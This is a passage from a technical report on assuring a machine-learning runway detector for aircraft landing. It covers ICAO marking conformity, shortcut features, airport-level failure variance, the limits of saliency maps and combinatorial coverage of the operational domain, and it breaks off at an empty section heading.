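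ICAO requires states to monitor runways and promptly report conditions such as construction work, standing water and snow. This helps with the temporary conditions that caused trouble for Waymo. If workers at Dunmarrow moved the threshold for a few months, the annex would also require the airport to turn the centreline before the new threshold into arrows and cover the other old markings there. For a very short closure, however, ICAO accepts movable markers instead of paint. The training data of a model trained on painted thresholds may not include such markers, even though the runway conforms to the annex throughout.

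The annex is least useful for specifying an airport's surroundings. ICAO defines an obstacle as an object that stands where aircraft move on the ground, rises above a surface that protects aircraft in flight, or has otherwise been assessed as a hazard to them. The canal at Dunmarrow meets none of these criteria, so it does not affect whether the airport conforms to the annex.

The obstacle rules keep tall objects out of the approach path, which helps give a camera the unobstructed view of the runway that Cappi and colleagues require. But the rules concern height and position, and ICAO has no reason to regulate the colour or shape of a field, a greenhouse roof or a stretch of water. A team has to look for these appearance factors by other means.

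### Which rows conformity can replace

Conformity can take over much of the marking row and some of the work behind other rows.

| Row of the parameter table | What Annex 14 provides | What the applicant still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme | The colour, form and size of each marking, with some options | Which markings are compulsory, the edition, and accepted national variations |
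| Width, length and surface | A duty on states to measure and report them | All the limits |
| Approach slope | No limit on the slope of the flight path | The limits |
| Lighting type | Standard layouts, from which states may file differences | "Any", or a list of accepted layouts |
| Surroundings | Limits on obstacles | The whole rule |

A domain defined by Annex 14 still needs explicit limits on runway width, surface and approach slope. The annex covers runways both 18 and 60 metres wide, but testing a model only on runways at least 30 metres wide provides no evidence of how it performs at 18. Surface needs a limit because a grass runway with no paint can conform, and approach slope needs one because ICAO covers the design of flight procedures in separate documents.

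Lighting varies enough that an entry of "any" is still hard to satisfy. The American list includes several approach-light systems that differ from the annex. One is a row of flashing lights at 90-metre intervals that extends 450 metres from the threshold.

An applicant who refers to the annex for the markings doesn't have to define a threshold marking or a centreline from scratch, and a reviewer in any country can look up the same definition. Using conformity with the annex to decide which runways belong to the domain takes more work. For a domain that covers 30 countries, someone would have to read 30 versions of GEN 1.7, trace the entries to national rules and repeat the work after each amendment. It is more practical to take the definitions from the annex, use the filed differences to find variations that the data should include, and check a recent photograph of each runway for the required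 markings.

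## Finding the appearance factors the parameters leave out

When a model does well at one airport and badly at another with the same parameter values, the parameters probably leave something out. Suppose it misses the runway in 1 per cent of the images from the first airport and 7 per cent of those from the second, in the same light and over the same distances. The Dunmarrow example included the canal from the start, but here a team would know only the failure rates and would have to work back to the cause.

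Some appearance factors that the parameters leave out, such as dark asphalt on dark peat, make a runway hard for anyone to see. Others matter only because the model learned to rely on something in the image other than the runway.

### Shortcut features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named this dependence. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. A shortcut feature is the image feature that the rule uses.

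In a small demonstration, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed. It had learned where stars appear instead of what they look like. Position and shape both predicted the right answer in the training data, so a test on similar data could not show which one the network had learned.

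Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case that is close to the runway problem. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did well at the hospitals that supplied its data and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A runway model could similarly learn to recognise airports, and testing it on new pictures of the same airports would not reveal this. Collecting more data may not help, because Geirhos and colleagues find that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts.

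| Possible shortcut feature | How a model could come to depend on it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel taxiway | Most large airports have one, so two parallel strips are a good sign of a runway | Conjecture |
| A road just before the threshold | From far away, the road is easier to see than the end of the runway | Conjecture |
| A recurrent terminal layout | If terminals usually stand beside the middle of the runway, they help to locate it | Conjecture |
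| Artefacts of one imagery supplier | Runways from that supplier share a texture or colour | Observed |
| Details of the training runways | The model sees the same few runways thousands of times | Observed indirectly |

The three conjectures are based on how airports look, not on experiments, though they have some general support. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested image classifiers on objects of different sizes in different positions, and found that most relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. Toulouse's runway is also small from 6 kilometres away, covering roughly 120 of the million pixels in a LARD 2.0 image. However, the study tested classifiers of everyday objects, and a detector trained to find runways may behave differently.

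The evidence on imagery suppliers is more direct. It includes the detector that did well only on X-Plane images and a study of what happens inside such a model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues trained a network on LARD 2.0 to locate runway corners. They broke its internal activity into 512 recurring patterns and measured how often each occurred in images from four sources. They labelled the half with the steadiest rates across sources "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". The network relied about 82 per cent on contentful patterns, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and 18 per cent on stylistic ones.

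This is a useful check for dependence on a supplier, but it would not detect dependence on an airport's surroundings. The canal at Dunmarrow would appear in all four sources, so a pattern that responded to canals could count as contentful. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that any artefact shared by all four sources poses the same problem. A high score also does not guarantee accuracy. A second network, trained from scratch, scored almost the same (80 per cent), but its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

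The evidence that models memorise runways comes from the *VLS Project Report* by Daedalean and the FAA, which describes how Daedalean developed its landing system. The table gives the network's error in locating the threshold at one stage of training.

| Images | Median error | 95 per cent of errors are below |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels |
| Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 pixels | 31.9 pixels |
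| An airfield in Florida | 1.8 pixels | 12.9 pixels |
| Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 pixels | 51.6 pixels |
| Runways excluded from training | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels |

Daedalean and the FAA concluded that the model had "memorized some aspects of the runways in the training set" and needed further development. The network produced an uncertainty estimate with each answer. If those estimates had been accurate, about 68 per cent of errors would have been within one estimated standard deviation. On the excluded runways, only 27 per cent of the threshold errors were, so the estimates were too low where the network was least accurate. This evidence of memorisation is indirect, because the excluded runways may have been harder to locate.

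### When the parameters are sufficient

A set of parameters is sufficient for a model if, for any given parameter values, the failure rate is the same at every airport. With x for the parameter values, this means P(failure | x, airport) = P(failure | x). x has to include light, weather and distance as well as the airport parameters. Otherwise an airport could look difficult only because the team photographed it in poor light.

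EASA's remark that nobody can codify every background suggests that the condition will never hold exactly. The applicant can instead measure how far it is from holding, using a mixed model, a regression that includes a separate random term for each airport:

logit P(failure) = a + b·x + u

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The constant a sets the overall level, b contains the effects of the parameters, and u is each airport's remaining effect. The model assumes that u is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the parameters are sufficient, s is zero.

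Suppose a typical airport, with u = 0, fails 1 per cent of the time. Its logit is ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. If s is 0.2, an airport two standard deviations worse has a logit of −4.2 and fails about 1.5 per cent of the time. If s is 1, such an airport has a logit of −2.6 and fails about 6.9 per cent of the time.

| s | Two standard deviations better | Typical airport | Two standard deviations worse | Average over all airports |
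|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 6.9% | 1.6% |

The average failure rate rises only from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent as s goes from 0.2 to 1, so it hardly reveals the problem. Under a normal distribution, about one airport in 44 is more than two standard deviations worse than typical. If 1,000 airports qualify and s is 1, about 23 have failure rates above 6.9 per cent. Failures at these airports may also be more dangerous than scattered ones. Software that smooths its estimates over successive frames can ignore an occasional bad frame, but a canal stays in view for much of the approach and can cause errors in many frames in a row.

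Published results give little idea of how large s is. *Joint airport runway segmentation and line detection* (2025) reports overlap scores between 0.951 and 0.966, where 1 is a perfect match, across different airports and conditions such as night and smog. The range is narrow, but it mixes the effects of airport and weather, and a good average overlap can hide complete misses. Dario and colleagues tested a detector on 2,212 images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training, and it made an error in about 20 per cent of the images under a strict standard. Their figure combines all 79 runways, so it gives no estimate of s. In the Daedalean results, the median error at Brno is five times that at Buochs, but the approaches may have differed in distance and light.

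A team that fits the mixed model needs a second random term, which varies by landing, because frames from the same landing resemble each other. It also needs enough airports, since thousands of images from five airports provide very little information about s.

Whether a parameter set is sufficient also depends on the model. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared image models with similar accuracy and found that they used substantially different irrelevant features. One responded more to broad, low-level cues and another to finer details. A set that is sufficient for one version of a runway model may therefore be insufficient for the next, even if both have the same test score.

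### Searching for a missing factor

The first step is to rank the test airports by residual error, the part of the failure rate that the parameters do not explain. Raw failure rates are a poor guide because some runways will have high rates by chance. With 150 images per runway and a true failure rate of 1 per cent everywhere, about 2 per cent of runways would still have five or more failures. The mixed model reduces this problem by pulling its estimate of u towards zero for airports with little data.

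An automatic search for failures can't replace the ranking if it varies only the named parameters. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a search for missed runways in simulated images that varies the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The search can map where in those ranges the detector fails, but it can't identify a canal as the cause because it doesn't vary whether a canal is present.

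Next, people inspect images from the airports where the model does worst, preferably beside images from airports with the same parameter values where it does well. They should rule out ordinary explanations first. When Daedalean and the FAA reviewed the images with the largest errors, they found runways that were very far away, runways that were closer than the system's limits, and labelling mistakes. They concluded that there was no unexpected bias. But they ranked individual images by error, and a factor that raises one airport's failure rate from 1 to 7 per cent may produce none of the images with the largest errors.

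Ambiguity between parallel runways is another explanation to rule out. About 64 per cent of LARD 2.0's images come from airports with parallel runways. Valentin and colleagues removed the ambiguity by painting a small coloured mark in the corner of each such image to indicate the left, right or centre runway. A model without these marks could do badly at those airports whatever their surroundings.

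Suppose the inspection turns up a possible cause of the failures, a canal beside the runway. The team can test it by taking 500 images from airports where the model does well and painting a canal into each, changing nothing else. Because the editing itself could disturb the model, the team also paints a strip of moorland of the same size into another copy of each image as a control. If the model fails on 5 of the original images, 6 with the moorland strip and 30 with the canal, the canal is very probably the cause. The team should also paint over the canal in images from the worst airport and check that the model fails less often there.

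*Feature-Aware Test Generation* automates this kind of editing with an image generator. It applies the method to pictures of faces, cars and dogs, and one of its tasks is detection. The method's reliability depends on how well the generator can change one feature without altering others, which may be harder for a runway a few pixels wide than for a face.

Once the team has confirmed a factor, it can exclude the affected airports, as the table's rule on surroundings does, or train the model to ignore the factor, which keeps those airports in the domain if it works. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) uses a separate set of images to identify shortcuts that a model may be using, then retrains the model to make consistent predictions without them. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation*, a face classifier retrained on corrected images kept its accuracy of 0.997 on standard tests. However, Fatima and colleagues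 found that current methods of this kind do not bring considerable gains in the worst cases when an object's size and position change, as a runway's do throughout an approach.

After either remedy, the team should refit the mixed model. If the canal was the cause, the estimate of u for that airport should move towards zero. The airports used in the search have influenced the domain or the model, so the final test needs new held-out airports.

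### What saliency maps can contribute

People may not notice the relevant difference between two airports, so teams also use explanation methods to suggest possible factors. The most common is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. Daedalean and the FAA used two versions, partly to check whether a model for general types of runway relied on objects unrelated to the runway.

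In one test, researchers moved a blurred square of 8 by 8 pixels across a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and recorded how much the calculated position changed on approaches at Brno, Buochs and a Florida airfield. The model was most sensitive to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon. As the aircraft got closer at Buochs, however, the corners became less important and the surroundings more important, especially for the estimates of glide slope, distance and altitude.

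In the second version, they blurred either the whole runway or everything else and tracked the errors over one approach at each airport. They blurred regions instead of blacking them out because a black patch is so unlike the training images that it might cause errors by itself. Blurring the runway almost always increased the errors more, as they had hoped. They marked some exceptions for further study, including the period from 58 to 38 seconds before the threshold in Florida.

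Using information outside the runway is not always a fault. Lines parallel to the runway share its vanishing point in the image, so a model could correctly work out the runway's direction from a parallel canal. The same model would get the direction wrong at an airport where the canal runs at a slight angle to the runway.

LIME, another explanation method, fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, that imitates the complex one for inputs close to a single example (XAI Tutorials, *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*). For images, the software usually hides different combinations of segments and records how the output changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues published BE-LIME, a method for explaining runway detectors, in 2025. Bougacha and colleagues list it among the work that uses LARD.

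Distant runways are difficult for any method based on segments. If the software divides a LARD 2.0 image into 100 segments, each is about 100 pixels across. At 6 kilometres, Dunmarrow's runway and canal are only 30 pixels apart, so both could easily fall in the same segment. Smaller segments would separate them but would require many more runs of the model.

Explanations can also mislead, which is the larger problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs so that they depended on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Saliency methods could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them, but were less effective for the blur. The researchers could not conclusively tell the faulty models from normal ones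 by comparing explanations of images without the planted feature. The saliency methods also raised false alarms about models that did not use the feature.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models with the help of explanations. None of the explanation methods worked for participants who had not been told what to look for. Only one helped those who had been told, and only with visible features. That method measures a model's dependence on a concept that the user names in advance.

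*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But it too evaluates them by comparing models that have a known shortcut with models without it, and a runway team has no model it knows to be free of shortcuts.

Saliency maps also can't highlight something that is absent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images. When given an image of a sheep without the patch, it often answered "cow", and a saliency map of that image could not show why. The researchers found the cause only by tracing the error back to the training images. Similarly, if a model depends on parallel taxiways and Dunmarrow has none, a saliency map of Dunmarrow will not show the missing taxiway.

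A saliency map that highlights the runway is only weak evidence that the model relies on the runway. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that a map can become more concentrated on the right region without showing that the model relies mainly on it. In a widely used set of brain scans, for example, models can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews attempts to check saliency maps by altering the highlighted pixels. The results of these checks depend on how large the altered areas are and what replaces them.

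This evidence supports starting the search with failure rates, which the team can measure without a theory of which image features the model uses. It also supports using explanations only to suggest candidate factors, which the team then tests by editing images.

### When the search may stop

A search that finds no missing appearance factors is weak evidence that there are none, unless the search could have found one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, published in 2025, tests an automated search on 130 models with 18 kinds of deliberately planted dependence on visual attributes, each adjustable in strength. A runway team could run a similar test on a small scale. One group would train a copy of the detector on images in which nearly every runway has a pond beside the threshold, and a second group, not told about the pond, would run the search.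 If the second group misses the pond, it is not reassuring when the same search finds nothing in the real detector.

A team can reasonably stop when its search finds planted factors of the size that matters, a fresh batch of airports produces no unexplained bad results, and the upper confidence limit for s, not just the best estimate, is small enough. If the typical failure rate is 1 per cent and the applicant can tolerate 1.5 per cent at an airport two standard deviations worse than typical, that limit can be at most about 0.2.

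Even then, a factor may be missing. If 2 per cent of qualifying airports have some troublesome feature, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of 40 randomly chosen test airports has it (0.98⁴⁰). The feature then has no effect on the ranking or on the estimate of s, and nobody has a reason to try it in an edited image. Two features may also cause failures only when they occur together.

The assumption of a normal distribution is weakest for these airports. If s is 0.2, an airport with a failure rate of 6.9 per cent is ten standard deviations from typical, which is practically impossible under the mixed model. A single canal could still produce that rate, because its effect is unrelated to the small differences among the other airports.

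Monitoring in flight can catch some of the resulting failures. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, which check the aircraft's position and attitude, the general appearance of the image and the detector's internal activity. Together they rejected about half of the images in which the detector made an error, but they also rejected correctly handled images that made up 31 per cent of the whole test set. The appearance monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the number of edges, and a canal in the image might change these very little.

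## Covering combinations of airport parameters

A dataset can also have gaps among the parameters that the applicant has named. For example, it may include every allowed surface and every allowed kind of paint but lack one combination of the two.

One measure of the contrast between a marking and the pavement around it is (p − s)/(p + s), where p is the share of light the paint reflects and s is the share the pavement reflects. Suppose fresh white paint reflects 70 per cent, worn grey paint 40 per cent, pale concrete 35 per cent and dark asphalt 10 per cent. These values are invented, but their pattern is realistic.

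| Contrast | Fresh white paint | Worn grey paint |
|---|---|---|
| Dark asphalt | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pale concrete | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Wear removes a fifth of the markings' contrast on asphalt but four-fifths on concrete. A team that has photographed one runway with worn paint on asphalt and another with fresh paint on concrete has covered both surfaces and both paint conditions, but not worn paint on concrete, where the markings almost vanish. Good results on those two runways, at contrasts of 0.60 and 0.33, would not support a claim about worn paint on concrete, at 0.07. ICAO notes that a black outline makes white markings easier to see on a light surface, but not every airport paints one.

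### Cells, pairs and covering arrays

To find such gaps systematically, the team divides each parameter into classes. The example below uses invented classes and omits runway length to keep the numbers small.

| Parameter | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Markings | Annex 14 or FAA pattern, each with fresh or worn paint | 4 |
| Lighting type | No approach lights, ICAO's three standard layouts, any other layout | 5 |
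| Surface brightness | Dark, medium, light | 3 |
| Surroundings | Farmland, forest, moor, desert, buildings, water | 6 |
| Approach slope | Up to 3.2 degrees, over 3.2 and up to 3.5, over 3.5 | 3 |
| Width | 30–34 m, 35–44 m, 45–54 m, 55–60 m | 4 |

A cell is a combination of one class from each parameter. There are 4 × 5 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 4,320 cells, and each approach to a runway falls into one of them. Adding length as a parameter with three classes would triple the number to 12,960.

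There are far fewer pairs of values. Markings and lighting have 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, markings and surface have 4 × 3 = 12, and the total for all 15 pairs of parameters is 257. Each approach covers 15 of these, one for each pair of parameters. Covering all 257 takes at least 30 approaches, because lighting and surroundings alone have 5 × 6 = 30 pairs and each approach includes only one of them.

| Combinations of | Number in the domain | Supplied by one approach | Fewest approaches that could cover them all |
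|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Two parameters | 257 | 15 | 30 |
| Three parameters | 1,391 | 20 | At least 120 |
| All six parameters | 4,320 | 1 | 4,320 |

A dataset's t-way coverage is the share of these combinations that it contains, where t is the number of parameters combined. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as |Dₜ|/|Uₜ|, where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the data and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. A dataset with 206 of the 257 pairs would have a two-way coverage of about 80 per cent.

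The idea comes from software testing, where a tester can choose every setting. A covering array is a list of test cases that together contain every t-way combination. With three parameters of two classes each, for example, four cases cover all the pairs, although there are eight cells:

| Case | Surface | Paint | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark | Fresh | Narrow |
| 2 | Dark | Worn | Wide |
| 3 | Light | Fresh | Wide |
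| 4 | Light | Worn | Narrow |

Thirty cases are enough to cover every pair of classes across the six airport parameters. A standard array of 25 cases covers all pairs for six parameters with five classes each. Where a parameter has fewer than five classes, merging the extra ones keeps every pair covered. Five more cases cover the pairs that include the sixth type of surroundings.

Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak, of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend measuring combinations of inputs for autonomous systems because structural coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, does not suit neural networks. Structural coverage records which parts of the code the tests have executed. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that tests reach 100 per cent structural coverage of a neural network too easily, and that doing so does not reveal unintended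 behaviour or insufficient data. A runway detector carries out the same calculations on almost any image, whatever the airport.

Testing every pair may not be enough either. Kuhn's earlier studies of faults in conventional software found that most failures depended on one or two parameters, and that none of those examined depended on more than six. Nobody has established a similar limit for runway detectors, and with six parameters, six-way coverage means testing all 4,320 cells. A detector that fails only on narrow, pale runways with worn paint could pass a test of every pair. Case 4 above happens to include that combination, but another array could cover every pair without it.

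A covering array also works only if someone can produce each case on request. One of its 30 rows might specify a pale runway 30 metres wide in a desert, with worn FAA markings, no approach lights and a slope of 3.6 degrees, and there may be no such airport. A runway team therefore has to start from the approaches it could photograph, record the classes of each one, and calculate the coverage they provide.

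The team can still choose well among the available airports by starting with any approach and repeatedly adding the one that supplies the most missing pairs. Software testers do something similar when they reorder an existing set of tests so that the most useful run first. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) distinguishes this reordering from generating new tests in a good order, which has no equivalent for a team without its own airports. The selection may not be the smallest possible, but it avoids adding a tenth wide runway on farmland while narrow runways on moors are missing.

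### How much of the domain LARD 2.0 could fill

The roughly 980 runways in LARD 2.0 are probably runway ends, which would mean the dataset covers about 490 physical runways. Bougacha and colleagues list four runways at Toulouse, 14L, 14R, 32L and 32R, which are the ends of two physical runways, and they calibrate each landing threshold separately. The average of 3.8 per airport is also plausible for runway ends but would be surprisingly high for physical runways.

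Counting runway ends separately is reasonable here because the membership test applies to one approach to one runway. The two ends of a strip may differ in slope, lighting, paint and the ground before the threshold, but they have the same width and usually the same surface. If only one strip in the data is 38 metres wide, pictures of both its ends are not two independent examples of that width.

Even if every end fell into a different cell, 980 ends would fill only 22.7 per cent of the 4,320 cells. If both ends of each strip always had the same classes, they could fill at most 11.3 per cent. The real share is probably lower, because busy airports resemble each other. If all of them had fresh paint, slopes of no more than 3.2 degrees and widths in the top two classes, while lighting, surface and surroundings varied freely, they could fill at most 2 × 5 × 3 × 6 × 1 × 2 = 360 cells, or 8 per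 cent, and 141 of the 257 pairs, or 55 per cent.

The 110,000 images do not improve these figures, because pictures of the same runway end from different distances almost always belong to the same airport cell. Exceptions can occur when one image supplier photographed the runway end before it was repainted and another did so afterwards.

A table of airports also needs different tools from a set of images. The model's input is an image with about three million colour values, while the table has only six entries per approach. Belkacem and colleagues tested completeness assessment methods on both kinds of data and found that not every method suits both. Counting combinations works on the table, but the appearance of the images needs other checks.

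### EASA's boxes and the ForMuLA study

EASA suggests checking completeness with boxes it calls hypercubes, which are the same as cells. It says the number of divisions should follow from the granularity each parameter requires, but gives no rule for finding that granularity. The choice has a large effect. Merging the four width classes into two would halve the number of cells and probably raise the measured coverage, even with no new airports.

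For small sets of parameters, EASA also mentions an analysis that finds which combinations account for 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the data. This would show an imbalance that can't be seen from a count of filled cells. If half of the approaches were in 12 cells, the applicant would have strong evidence about those cells and very little about the rest.

For the final version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, EASA repeats the request in LM-16 to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Taken literally, this could mean the 15 pairs of parameters rather than the 257 pairs of values. An applicant could then report one result for width and slope together without having tested a narrow runway with a steep approach. Only a requirement to cover all pairs of values would have exposed the missing combination of worn paint and concrete.

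EASA and Collins Aerospace tried out a check of this kind in the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). The test case, described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in ground maintenance. The project mainly studied mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour, and used statistical methods to assess the data.

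*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) finds ForMuLA's completeness check too loose. The check divides the domain into subspaces and tests whether each has enough examples. ForMuLA demonstrated it with only two parameters, mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by looking at a plot, and did not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

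Two categorical parameters are easy to inspect by eye, and that may be enough for bearings. The airport domain has six parameters, which form 15 pairs. A team could plot and inspect every pair, but no plot would show all six parameters at once. Cofer considers it possible to cover the inputs densely for some simple systems with a few numerical inputs, but explicitly excludes images. For vision, he asks whether engineers could move from "pixel space" to "scenario space" and measure completeness by what a scene contains. The 4,320 cells are a small scenario space.

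### The DLR method

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a method that replaces the visual check with a calculation. The first four of its five steps reduce the number of cells or set their size.

In the grouping step, the team combines parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain. In the airport example, the team could replace surface brightness and paint wear with three classes of contrast. Markings and surface would then have 2 patterns × 3 contrasts = 6 combinations instead of 12, which would halve the number of cells to 2,160. The dangerous combination of worn paint and concrete would also become a class of its own. Stefani and colleagues warn that grouping can hide differences that affect safety. For example, two runways with the same contrast between paint and pavement could still differ in how well the pavement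 stands out from the grass. The team should therefore temporarily split the groups again and check that no new problem appears.

The next step is to analyze dependencies between parameters. Some are deterministic, meaning they follow from a formula, and others are statistical. ICAO sets the number of stripes in a piano by runway width, but the annex allows an alternative pattern on wider runways, so width does not always determine the number. Statistical relationships are more common among airports. Wide runways tend to have elaborate lighting, and steep approaches tend to occur near hills or tall buildings. Estimating these tendencies helps the team decide which gaps to fill first, but it does not reduce the number of cells if the applicant has to cover every one regardless of its likelihood.

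The team then turns the relationships into constraints, which remove cells that cannot occur or do not affect safety. The team keeps any cell it is uncertain about.

In the fourth step, discretization, the team divides the remaining ranges into bins, using smaller bins where a small change affects safety more. For runway width, this favours smaller bins near 30 metres than near 60, because the same difference in metres is a larger fraction of a narrow runway's width.

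Finally, the team divides the number of filled cells by the number of cells remaining. Stefani and colleagues accept only a ratio of 1. If the ratio is lower, the team lists the missing combinations, creates new test scenarios from that list, and calculates the ratio again.

They demonstrated the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its domain has five variables:

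| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 1,500 feet above to 1,500 feet below | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 3,200 feet per minute up or down | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 3,200 feet per minute up or down | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues did not group the variables because there were so few. They reduced the number of combinations to 192,000 by considering only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level and by disregarding the previous advice.

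They then applied two constraints. The first limits the altitude difference between the two aircraft. With τ seconds remaining, an aircraft that changes altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute can come within 100 feet of the other's altitude only if the present difference is no more than 100 + 53.3τ feet. At 10 seconds, the limit is 633 feet, so the method drops encounters with larger differences. With more than about 26 seconds remaining, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and removes nothing. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints cut the total by 60.2 per cent, to 76,416.

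The existing data had 1.97 million rows but filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 per cent. Of the 76,416 combinations that remained after the constraints were applied, it filled 2,001, or 2.62 per cent. Coverage fell because the constraints removed many of the filled combinations. Although the data had not been collected to cover the combinations, the result shows that a large dataset can leave most of them empty.

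The first constraint rests on how fast an aircraft can climb or descend. The second is less convincing, because the system also gives advice when the aircraft are moving apart, and bad advice could send them back towards each other. The much larger reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, came from not varying two of the variables, so the remaining figures don't cover encounters with a climbing or descending aircraft. An applicant who reduced lighting to a single class called "any" would get a similar apparent improvement, but could no longer notice if every tested runway had approach lights.

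Stefani and colleagues exclude purely categorical parameters unless the team can put them on a scale, for example by converting times of day into levels of light. Marking scheme, lighting type and surroundings have no such scale. Only surface brightness, slope and width fit the method, and their combinations form 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 cells. The team could apply the method separately to each of the 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations of the other three parameters, but that gives 4,320 cells again.

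The exclusion is only a minor problem for counting combinations, since categories are already classes. It matters more for reducing the number of combinations to a manageable size. Physics can rule out some combinations, such as a collision within ten seconds from 1,500 feet away, but not a runway with American markings beside a forest.

### Impossible, empty and rare cells

Some combinations of parameter values are impossible and should not be counted. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* gives a software example in which constraints reduce 36 possible combinations to 34. Christensen and colleagues call the separate ranges of a domain its taxonomy, and the relationships between parameters its ontology. A table of ranges provides only the taxonomy, so the team has to identify the impossible combinations itself.

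In an airport domain, most exclusions come from the applicant's own rules. For example, one linked limit allows slopes above 3.5 degrees only on runways at least 45 metres wide, which excludes the steepest slope class at each of the two narrowest widths. Each of these two pairs occurs in 4 × 5 × 3 × 6 = 360 cells, so the rule removes 720 cells and leaves 3,600.

Other combinations look impossible but may occur, such as a steep slope with the most elaborate approach lights. Those lights serve landings in very poor visibility, which normally use a slope of about 3 degrees. But the same runway could have a second, steeper approach for clear weather, much as London City wants two slopes for the same runway, and the lights would still appear in images from the steeper approach. A team should check the published approaches before removing cells with this combination.

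For the remaining cells, the applicant can run the membership test over a worldwide airport database and compare the results with the dataset.

| Approaches in the cell | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|
| None in the world | Exclude the cell until an airport needs it, or test it in simulation |
| Some in the world, none in the data | Collect images at one or more of these airports, or exclude the cell |
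| Several in the world, from one airport in the data | Add another airport |
| All at one airport in the world | Test that airport and approve it by name, or exclude the cell |

If only 900 of the 3,600 cells contain a real approach, excluding the other 2,700 would not restrict any airline today, and the applicant would not have to make claims about airports that do not exist. It would also make the domain more like a list of approved airports, because a new runway in an excluded cell would require an amendment. Keeping those cells would require evidence that does not come from a real airport, which is one reason to build synthetic airports.

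Stefani and colleagues would let an applicant filter out very unlikely combinations if the authority agrees, since treating all combinations equally can direct effort to conditions that hardly ever occur. But a combination that is rare across all landings can be routine at one airport. Suppose a combination occurs at only one airport, which has ten of the 100,000 daily landings at all qualifying airports. The combination accounts for 0.01 per cent of landings, so a filter set at 0.1 per cent would remove it from the test plan. Yet it is present at every landing at that airport, about 3,650 a year. If the applicant leaves a rare combination untested, the domain should exclude it too.

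When a single airport supplies all the data for a cell, the team has to choose whether to use that data for training or testing. If it trains on the airport, it has no independent test of the cell. If it holds the airport out, it tests the model on a full combination that was absent from training, although the training data may include every pair of values. Holding the airport out is usually better, since a parametric domain relies on the model generalizing in this way. The team can also train a second version with the airport included and use it in service, but the test result applies only to the first version.

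When a cell contains only one airport, the cause of a failure is also unclear. If the model does badly at the only narrow runway on a moor, the cause may be that combination of parameters or something particular to the airport, such as a canal beside it. Testing at a second airport in the same cell would help to distinguish between the two. If no second airport exists anywhere, the claim for that cell applies to one named airport, and the applicant should test and approve it as such.

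### What a filled cell is worth

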